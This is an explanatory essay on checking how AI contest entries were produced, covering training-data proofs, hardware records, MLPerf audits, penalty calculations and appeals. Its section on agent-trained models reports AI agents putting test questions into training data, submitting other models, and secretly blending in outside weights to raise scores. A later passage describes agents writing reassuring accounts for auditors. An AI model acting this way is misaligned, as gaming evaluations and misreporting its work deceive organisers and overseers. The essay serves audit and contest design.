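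The contest let entrants use open-source designs but required them to reset the weights and retrain them on their own data. Asia Business Daily reported that Naver Cloud would have advanced on its scores alone but was eliminated for breaking this rule, while Upstage advanced. Naver said it had its own encoder. As far as the ministry's spokesman knew, the company had not asked beforehand whether it could use Qwen's encoder, and its explanation arrived after the evaluation had started. The case shows that an organiser can enforce a rule about a model's origins, at least when the weights are public and the entrant admits the facts.

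### Proving how a model was trained

To run a lineage or contamination test, an organiser must already suspect a particular parent model or benchmark. The organiser could avoid guessing by asking the developer to prove the model's entire training history. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) calls a method for doing this a proof-of-training-data protocol.

The developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the training data in the order of use, the code and settings, and checkpoints saved at regular intervals. The verifier could repeat the whole training run, but that would take as much computing as the original, which is a lot for a large model. It can instead pick a few segments, start from the checkpoint at the beginning of each, train on the listed data and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Different chips round numbers slightly differently,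 so the match will rarely be exact and the verifier has to allow a small margin. It must also check that the first checkpoint is random, or the developer could have started from another company's model.

Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments, and the developer trained on test questions in 10 of them but reported using other data. A verifier who repeats 50 segments chosen at random redoes 5% of the training and has about a 40% chance of including at least one of those 10. Raising the chance to 95% would require repeating about 260 segments. Random checks can therefore easily miss a brief episode of cheating, although they are good at exposing a largely invented training history. The verifier could improve its chances by choosing segments in which the model's test score rose unusually fast.

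Developers may not want to hand over their data. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes an early version in which the developer supplies hashes of the data, which reveal nothing about its content, and discloses only the data for the segments the verifier checks. The developer should have to submit the hashes before learning which segments will be checked. This keeps most of the data private, but the verifier can't search the undisclosed part for test questions.

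Such a protocol also doesn't reveal a training run that the developer leaves out. Hardware attestation could help, because a chip uses a secret key installed by its manufacturer to sign a record of what it has run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a related scheme in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. The developer must then provide a transcript that accounts for every snapshot. A developer who hid a run, or wrote a false history afterwards, would have to explain snapshots that don't match the transcript.

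| Method | What the developer supplies | What the organiser verifies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Data, code and settings | The whole run produces a matching model | As much computing as the original training |
| Proof of training data | The same, plus the order of the data and regular checkpoints | Selected segments lead from one checkpoint to the next | Part of the training again, storage, and disclosure of some data |
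| Hardware records | A transcript, and access to the chips or their signed records | The transcript accounts for what the chips recorded | Suitable chips, protected keys and inspections |

No contest seems to have required a proof-of-training-data protocol or hardware attestation. In the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA required that it be able to reproduce custom models, which is closer to full retraining. Upstage's logs and checkpoints were the right kind of material for a partial check, but an audience at a briefing can't repeat any of the training. Most contests also lack the money to check a large model this way, and many entrants have never had access to their base model's training history.

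### Models trained by AI agents

These checks are much more practical when the training is short and takes place during the contest. In PostTrainBench, an AI agent receives a base model and has to improve it on seven benchmarks by finding data and training the model further. The benchmark's developers have recorded cases of agents putting the test questions into the training data and of agents submitting a different model from the one they received.

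Du, Yang and colleagues published a detailed audit of such runs in *RSI-Master* (September 2026). Each agent had 12 hours and one graphics processor to improve Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base. An AI auditor, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6, then examined the instructions, commands, datasets, evaluation settings and chain of checkpoints behind each submission. Human experts rechecked every violation it reported and settled disputed cases.

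The auditor checks the training data for exact, partial and reworded copies of test questions. It also requires a complete record tracing the submitted checkpoint's weights back to the permitted base model, with the training commands and, if necessary, hashes. A violation at any step counts against the submission, so an agent can't make a contaminated model acceptable by training it a little more.

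One case shows why an audit needs to cover both data and weights. A system called Kimi Agent Swarm had combined four of its own checkpoints to do better on medical questions. It then mixed in weights from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the version that Alibaba's staff had trained, tried several proportions and settled on 20%. The submission therefore contained skills that the agent's training had not produced. A search of the training data would have found nothing wrong, but the chain of checkpoints revealed the outside model.

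When agents could work freely, Du and colleagues found at least one violation in 32.9% of submissions from the Codex harness and 8.2% of those from Claude Code. Both harnesses ran the same model, Kimi K3, so these rates do not describe OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The rates fell to 10.5% and 4.7% when the agents had to work through ExpOS, a set of tools that limits what they can change and keeps a permanent record of datasets, training runs and checkpoints. The researchers' own system, which also uses ExpOS, had a rate of 0%.

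That zero may be unreliable. The researchers were auditing their own system, and human experts rechecked only the violations that the AI auditor had found, so nobody knows how many it missed. Du and colleagues report high agreement between the auditor and the experts but give no figures for it. The rates also exclude attempts that the tools blocked, so a lower rate may mean only that an agent had fewer opportunities to break the rules.

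Under the audit rules, auditors record what happened separately from whether it broke a rule, and they may not apply a rule to a run that predates it. They also distinguish a full inspection that found nothing from a partial one, which cannot count as evidence that a run was clean.

ExpOS keeps the records while the agent works, so they are harder to tidy up than a history that an entrant writes after the contest. An organiser could also repeat the training behind a winning submission in 12 hours or less on one processor, instead of checking only a sample of segments. The audit doesn't cover Alibaba's original training of the base model, which may have included some of the benchmarks. That matters less for comparing agents, which all start from the same weights, than for judging the final model's ability.

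## Designing a prize or evaluation that inspects process

Terminal-Bench, Arena and the ICGA each tightened their rules after a dispute. The organiser of a new prize can choose the checks before anyone enters and skip any that the prize's purpose doesn't require. A hypothetical example is a $100,000 prize for an AI system that completes a research task without human help.

The task comes from a laboratory that has run several hundred battery cells until they failed and hasn't published the results. Each system receives the measurements from half of the cells and has 48 hours to work out why some failed early, predict how long each of the other cells lasted, and write a short report with the code behind its analysis. A program scores the predictions against the actual lifetimes, which the laboratory keeps secret, and battery experts grade the report.

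### The claim and the rules

The organiser should start by writing the claim it wants to be able to publish about the winner, such as "This version of the system solved the task in one attempt, using data its makers had not seen and at most $5,000 of computing, and nobody helped it once it had the data." Each part of the claim needs a rule, and evidence outside the entrant's control.

| Part of the claim | Rule | Main evidence |
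|---|---|---|
| This version of the system | Entrants hand over all code, instruction files and model names a week before the run | Digital fingerprints of the files on arrival and after the run |
| One attempt | Each company or research group gets one scored run, and the organiser publishes the result | The organiser's register of entrants and runs |
| Data its makers had not seen | The laboratory releases nothing before the run, and its staff may not enter | A log of who opened the data, and a search of each entry for traces of it |
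| At most $5,000 of computing | The run stops when the money runs out | Bills from accounts in the organiser's name |
| No human help | The system may exchange data only with approved services | The organiser's record of every connection |

The claim doesn't cover who wrote the code or how a company trained the underlying model. Covering either would require code comparison or tests of training history, which cost more and give less certain results.

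CAISI advises evaluators to include only the rules they intend to enforce in a task's instructions, and to include all of them. If nobody enforces a rule, a model that obeys it is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. In the battery prize, a system could read published papers and call commercial models, but it could not email a paper's author or hire someone online.

A numerical tolerance can settle small cases in advance. In *How exactly is phase 1 submission validation going to work?*, a forum thread about a contest that limits computation, the organiser expected to accept minor undercounting of operations. Programs could use up to 100 billion uncounted operations a second, provided that nobody had designed them to evade the meter. Intent is harder to check than the number of operations, and the organiser kept the final decision.

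### Running and recording the test

The organiser of the battery prize would run every entry itself on a newly rented machine, as First Proof did in its second round, but with tighter control over connections. First Proof blocked incoming connections from everyone except its own operator, but it let the systems connect out to the internet using access keys that the teams supplied. The prize organiser should open the accounts with the model companies itself and allow connections only to those companies and a stored copy of the scientific literature. This would stop entrants from passing off a person's typing as a model's output, and the companies would bill the organiser directly.

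*The LDBC Financial Benchmark* (2023), which describes a database benchmark, has a good template for the record. Its rules require an appointed auditor to perform the run, by remote login if necessary, and keep copies of the configuration files and results. The auditor's report must list and justify every setting that differs from the default, and include a signed letter stating that the result complies with a particular version of the rules. The battery prize would need the same, plus a timestamped log of every model call, command and file change, including those that failed.

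These records can still be useful years later. CAISI notes that public logs from SWE-bench let outsiders reassess its leaderboard after someone discovered agents could find the official fixes in the version history.

Battery experts would grade the reports without knowing which system wrote them. First Proof's problem contributors agreed not to work for AI companies between March and September 2026, and registered a description of their proof's strategy, novelty and difficulty beforehand. The laboratory could similarly register its own explanation of the failures before any system runs, so that nobody could later adjust the expected answer to suit a favoured entry.

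A separate group would examine how each system reached its answer. AI judges could read all the records, while people read the flagged ones and everything from the provisional winner. This group doesn't need to see the grades, and seeing them might make it more suspicious of a surprisingly good entry or more forgiving of a popular one.

### Compliance tests and audits in MLPerf

The industry consortium MLCommons runs the MLPerf benchmarks, which are a useful precedent because many entries contain trade secrets. The MLPerf inference benchmarks measure how fast a computer system runs AI models at a required accuracy. An entrant could cheat by returning stored answers or by calculating less carefully during the timed run.

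Proprietary software makes such tricks hard to find by reading code. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) describes tests that instead compare a system's behaviour under different conditions.

- The accuracy test records random answers during the timed run and compares them with answers from a separate accuracy run.
- The caching test measures speed on questions that are all different, then on questions that repeat. A system that is much faster on the repeats is probably storing answers.
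- The seed test changes the random number that determines which questions the system gets and when. A system tuned to the official sequence may slow down.
- The custom-data test replaces the usual dataset with another one.

A system that follows the rules should behave similarly in each comparison. In the 2019 round, 14 organisations made more than 600 submissions, and reviewers cleared 595 results as valid. These figures don't show how much cheating the tests prevented, because a company that expects to fail can decide not to enter.

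The tests take little time. MLCommons' *Submission Guidelines* ask for two or three extra runs of at least ten minutes in each test scenario. Entrants carry out these runs themselves, and under MLPerf's general rules they must explain any suspicious result to a review committee. But someone has to design suitable tests for each new model, and a 2024 version of the rules required no such tests for two of the nine models it listed.

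MLPerf also audits some entries more closely. Under Zhihan Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (2022), the auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, connects to the entrant's system and sets aside at least four hours. The auditor checks that the hardware and software match the submission, then repeats some of the tests. By convention, a performance difference of more than 2% counts as material.

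The auditor can choose which tests to repeat, or pick them at random. If an entry has ten results and two are dishonest, repeating three at random has a 53% chance of including at least one of the two. An auditor who already suspects a particular result should repeat that test, but adding a few random choices stops entrants from learning which results are safe to falsify.

One suggested check is to remove a layer from the neural network. The system should then run at about the same speed but give bad answers. If the answers are still good, they must be coming from somewhere else. The battery prize could use a similar check by running the winning system on a second, unpublished experiment in which a different factor shortened the cells' lives. A system that really analyzes the data should find the new cause, but one that relies on a hidden answer to the first experiment would get it wrong.

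Organizers can audit every entrant if each check is short. *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020) describes independent audits of all results. Auditors install each company's version of the test app on a factory-reset device and accept scores within 5% of those submitted.

### How large the penalty has to be

Most prize organisers can't afford to audit every entry in detail, so they must work out how much checking is enough to make cheating unprofitable. Let G be what an entrant gains by cheating successfully and P what they lose if caught, both compared with entering honestly. Let a be the probability that the organiser audits the entry, and d the probability that an audit detects the cheating.

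The chance of being caught is a × d, so the chance of escaping is 1 − ad. On average, cheating brings the entrant

(1 − ad)G − adP

Cheating doesn't pay when this is negative, which means

adP > (1 − ad)G

Dividing by ad gives the threshold the penalty must exceed, G × (1 − ad) ÷ ad. If the organiser audits one entry in five and detects 80% of the cheating in those entries, ad is 0.16 and the penalty must exceed 5.25G. If it audits every winner, ad rises to 0.8 and the penalty need only exceed 0.25G. The table applies the formula to a gain of $100,000.

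| Chance of an audit | Chance that an audit detects cheating | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | $900,000 |
| 20% | 80% | $525,000 |
| 100% | 50% | $100,000 |
| 100% | 80% | $25,000 |
| 100% | 95% | $5,300 |

Withholding the prize doesn't count towards the penalty P, because it only stops the cheat from gaining G. If there is no other punishment, P is zero and cheating is worth trying unless detection is certain.

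The figures in the last three rows still apply if the organiser audits only provisional winners. If a cheat wins with probability w, the cheat's expected gain is then w × [(1 − d)G − dP]. The value of w affects the size of the gain but not whether it is positive. If a detailed audit takes four days of work at $800 a day, auditing one winner costs $3,200, while auditing 40 entrants would cost $128,000, more than the prize. If the winner failed, the organiser would need to audit the runner-up too.

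A penalty of $25,000 is harder to impose. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes a testing platform on which participants put up collateral and lose it if they behave maliciously. A deposit that large would keep out students and most university groups, who have no more reason to cheat than companies do. A smaller deposit combined with a ban of several years would probably be fairer, and publishing a finding of cheating would hurt any entrant that depends on its reputation. Raising the chance of detection, d, from 80% to 95% would also reduce the necessary penalty by almost four-fifths.

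The model leaves out a lot. G includes publicity, which could be worth far more than $100,000 to an AI company, and rank, which largely motivated Kaggle's PetFinder winner. Entrants also act on the risk they perceive, which may be lower than the real risk. The value of d should be the chance of detecting the cheat's best method, because a careful cheat will avoid the methods that auditors usually catch. Penalties don't deter honest mistakes, or shortcuts that an agent takes without its user's knowledge.

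Large penalties also threaten honest entrants. If the organiser audits 20% of entries, wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones it audits, and treats every flag as proof, a $525,000 penalty would cost each honest entrant an average of 0.2 × 0.05 × $525,000, or $5,250. An average loss of that size would deter sensible people from entering.

### Why a flag is not a verdict

The risk of punishing honest entrants is greatest when cheating is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 entrants cheat, and a reviewer catches 90% of the cheats but wrongly flags 5% of the honest entrants. The reviewer will flag 18 cheats and 49 of the 980 honest entrants, so only 18 of the 67 flagged entrants, or about 27%, cheated.

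A second check can improve this considerably if it uses different evidence. For the battery prize, the second check could be a rerun on the second experiment. In the table, the rerun is also assumed to flag 90% of the cheats it examines and wrongly flag 5% of the honest entries.

| Stage | Cheats remaining | Honest entries remaining | Share that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 20 | 980 | 2% |
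| Flagged by the reviewer | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Confirmed by the second check | about 16 | about 2.5 | 87% |

Asking a second AI judge to read the same record would help much less, because both judges might misread the same unusual command. If the second judge confirmed all 18 cheats and repeated half of the false alarms, only 42% of the entries it confirmed would be actual cheats.

The second check weakens deterrence because it clears some cheats. Overall detection falls from 90% to 81%, which roughly doubles the minimum penalty for an audited winner, from 0.11G to 0.23G. This tradeoff is well worth accepting when the alternative is punishing dozens of honest entrants.

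A flag on a winner deserves more weight than a flag on an average entry. If cheating makes an entry ten times as likely to win, about 17% of winners will have cheated, and the first reviewer's flag on a winner will be right about 79% of the time, which still leaves about one accusation in five false. Even two checks together would wrongly flag two or three of the 980 honest entrants, so anyone facing a penalty needs a way to show that the checks were wrong.

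### Appeals

An appeal in the battery prize could work like this.

1. The organiser sends the entrant the rule, the relevant passages of the record and the reason for suspicion. It holds back the prize but announces nothing.
2. The entrant has ten days to reply, and may ask for another run on data that the organiser has kept in reserve.
3. Three people who had no part in the first decision, and no stake in the result, decide the case. The Rybka dispute shows why this matters, because one of its investigators had written a program that Rybka's author was accused of copying.
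4. The organiser publishes the decision and the reasons if it upholds the charge. If it clears the entrant, it publishes them only with the entrant's consent.

The panel should decide separately whether to change the score and whether to punish the entrant. If a system found the missing lifetimes on an unprotected disk, its score shouldn't stand, whoever was at fault. The panel should ban an entrant only if there is strong evidence that a person knew about the cheating or arranged it.

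A review with objections and replies can be quick. In MLPerf's 2022 schedule, 26 days passed between the submission deadline and publication. Every entrant had to review at least one rival's submission and could read all the others. Objectors had to cite the lines of code and the rule they broke. The accused entrant could then fix the problem, and the committee could waive faults that changed performance by less than 2%. If a fix failed, the committee could move the result to a division with looser rules or ask the entrant to withdraw it.

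Rivals have the knowledge and motive to review entries carefully, work an organiser would otherwise have to pay for, but they also have a motive to complain too much. MLPerf openly accepts this and lets entrants vote on disputes about their own submissions, on the theory that competing interests will balance out. That may work among two dozen companies that meet again every few months, but it would be risky for a one-off prize, where several losing teams could vote together against the winner.

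The procedure for complaints after publication is a better model for the battery prize. Any MLCommons member can object to a published result if correcting it would reduce performance by more than 5%. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the complaint. If they take it up, an investigator with no conflict of interest writes a short report that includes the accused entrant's response.

MLPerf's reviews are confidential, and entrants can withdraw results until a few days before publication. An entrant caught before then may lose little more than the result. These rules are reasonable for a benchmark meant mainly to produce accurate numbers, and they probably make companies more willing to admit mistakes. A prize needs a stronger deterrent, so its rules should stop entrants from avoiding a finding by withdrawing once an inquiry has begun.

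### Assessors inside AI companies

The battery prize's records would not cover what happens on the servers of the company that runs the underlying model. If that company entered the prize, an employee could in principle edit an answer, or the service could write 100 reports and return the best. Checking for this would require somebody inside the company.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to give outsiders this kind of access, though for assessing safety rather than judging contests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and said that evaluators need expertise and independence and should hold no equity in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment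 and workspace and could use internal tools.

METR published its first results from this access on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff members and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models. The staff time amounts to roughly half a year's work for one person, far more than a $100,000 prize could support for each entrant.

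The access led to published disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than redacting evidence without telling readers,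 but outsiders can't test an inference without seeing the evidence for it, and METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Before METR published these results, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not restrain Anthropic because of the two organisations' social ties, METR's small staff, and Anthropic's ability to revoke any authority it gave METR. The published disagreement counts a little against the worry about independence, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement after a report it disliked.

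OpenAI has also changed how it works with outside testers. It has supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, usually of particular capabilities. In October 2025, METR (2025) published a review of how OpenAI had tested whether its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b could be fine-tuned for dangerous uses. OpenAI set a narrow scope, and a confidentiality agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval for the published text. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

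A prize organiser could borrow from these agreements and add a condition of its own. The assessor would have a narrow task, such as confirming which model version answered, how many answers the service generated and whether any employee could alter them. The assessor would publish a verdict of "confirmed", "contradicted" or "unable to tell" on each point. The company could redact the details but not the verdict. It could also end the access at any time, but it would then lose the prize, which gives the organiser leverage over the company that METR lacks.

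### Cost, secrecy and unusual methods

Process inspection is expensive mainly because it takes experts' time. In First Proof's June round, every system's model use would have fitted within the battery prize's $5,000 limit. The organiser can save most of the experts' time by automating the simple checks, reading only flagged and winning runs in detail, and running expensive tests only in disputed cases. If it can't manage even that much inspection, it should publish a weaker claim about the winner.

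Companies may refuse to show their code to an organiser, let alone to rivals, so MLPerf makes some allowance for this. For inspection of inference entries, a company can describe parts of its method in pseudo-code or prose. It can also enter a product that isn't yet on sale, but it must then enter the released product in a later round with at least equal performance, or MLPerf marks the earlier result invalid. Kanter (2026), in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, reported a record 24 participating organisations. Companies still enter under these rules, although that figure doesn't include those that stayed out.

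Secrecy can also be temporary. *Benchmarking is Broken* suggests showing reviewers small random portions of a live test in a form they can't copy. The reviewers would check these against a fingerprint recorded earlier and rerun the scoring. Once the test is retired, the platform would publish the questions, answers and logs so that others can find what the reviewers missed. The battery prize could likewise seal a company's code for a year and then publish it. The prize would already have been paid by then, so the rules would have to let the organiser reclaim the money if someone found a violation.

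Reviewers may also mistake an unfamiliar method for cheating. For example, a system that ignores the usual battery models and finds a pattern in the first few charging cycles might look as if it had relied on leaked data. MLPerf reduces this problem by listing every forbidden technique and giving only examples of permitted ones. A reviewer who can't name the broken rule has no grounds for an objection, however odd the method looks. MLPerf's open division also accepts changes to the model, as long as the entrant documents them.

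Another objection is that entrants will show the auditor something other than what they did. A company could demonstrate a clean version of its system on the day of the audit, or train an agent to write a reassuring account of its reasoning. The organiser should therefore audit the run that earned the score, and give more weight to commands, connections and files than to the agent's explanations. It also helps to tell entrants only that the organiser may run their frozen system again on another experiment, because the easiest way to prepare for that is to build a system that can analyse batteries.

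EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An assessor who works on site may notice things that no test would find, but a repeatable test lets someone else discover that the assessor was wrong.

### Claims that need only an outcome check

Much of this work is unnecessary if the sponsor only wants good predictions. A battery company choosing which cells to sell doesn't care whether a person helped the program that identified the weak ones. It can score each entry on cells whose lifetimes nobody yet knows, though it still has to limit the number of submissions.

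If the company wants to use the program on next year's cells, it also needs to run the program on new data without its makers' help, but it doesn't need to know who wrote the code or what the original run cost. Inspecting the process becomes necessary when the claim is about how the work was done, such as that nobody intervened or that the system needed only one attempt.

The organiser could therefore split the prize, paying $60,000 for the best predictions, with people and machines competing on equal terms, and $40,000 for the best result by a system working alone. Only entrants for the $40,000 would need to undergo the controlled run and the audit. Teams that relied on human experts could compete openly for the larger sum, so they would have less reason to hide them. With detection at 80% and every winner audited, the penalty for falsely claiming autonomy would need to exceed $10,000 instead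 of $25,000, ignoring the value of publicity.
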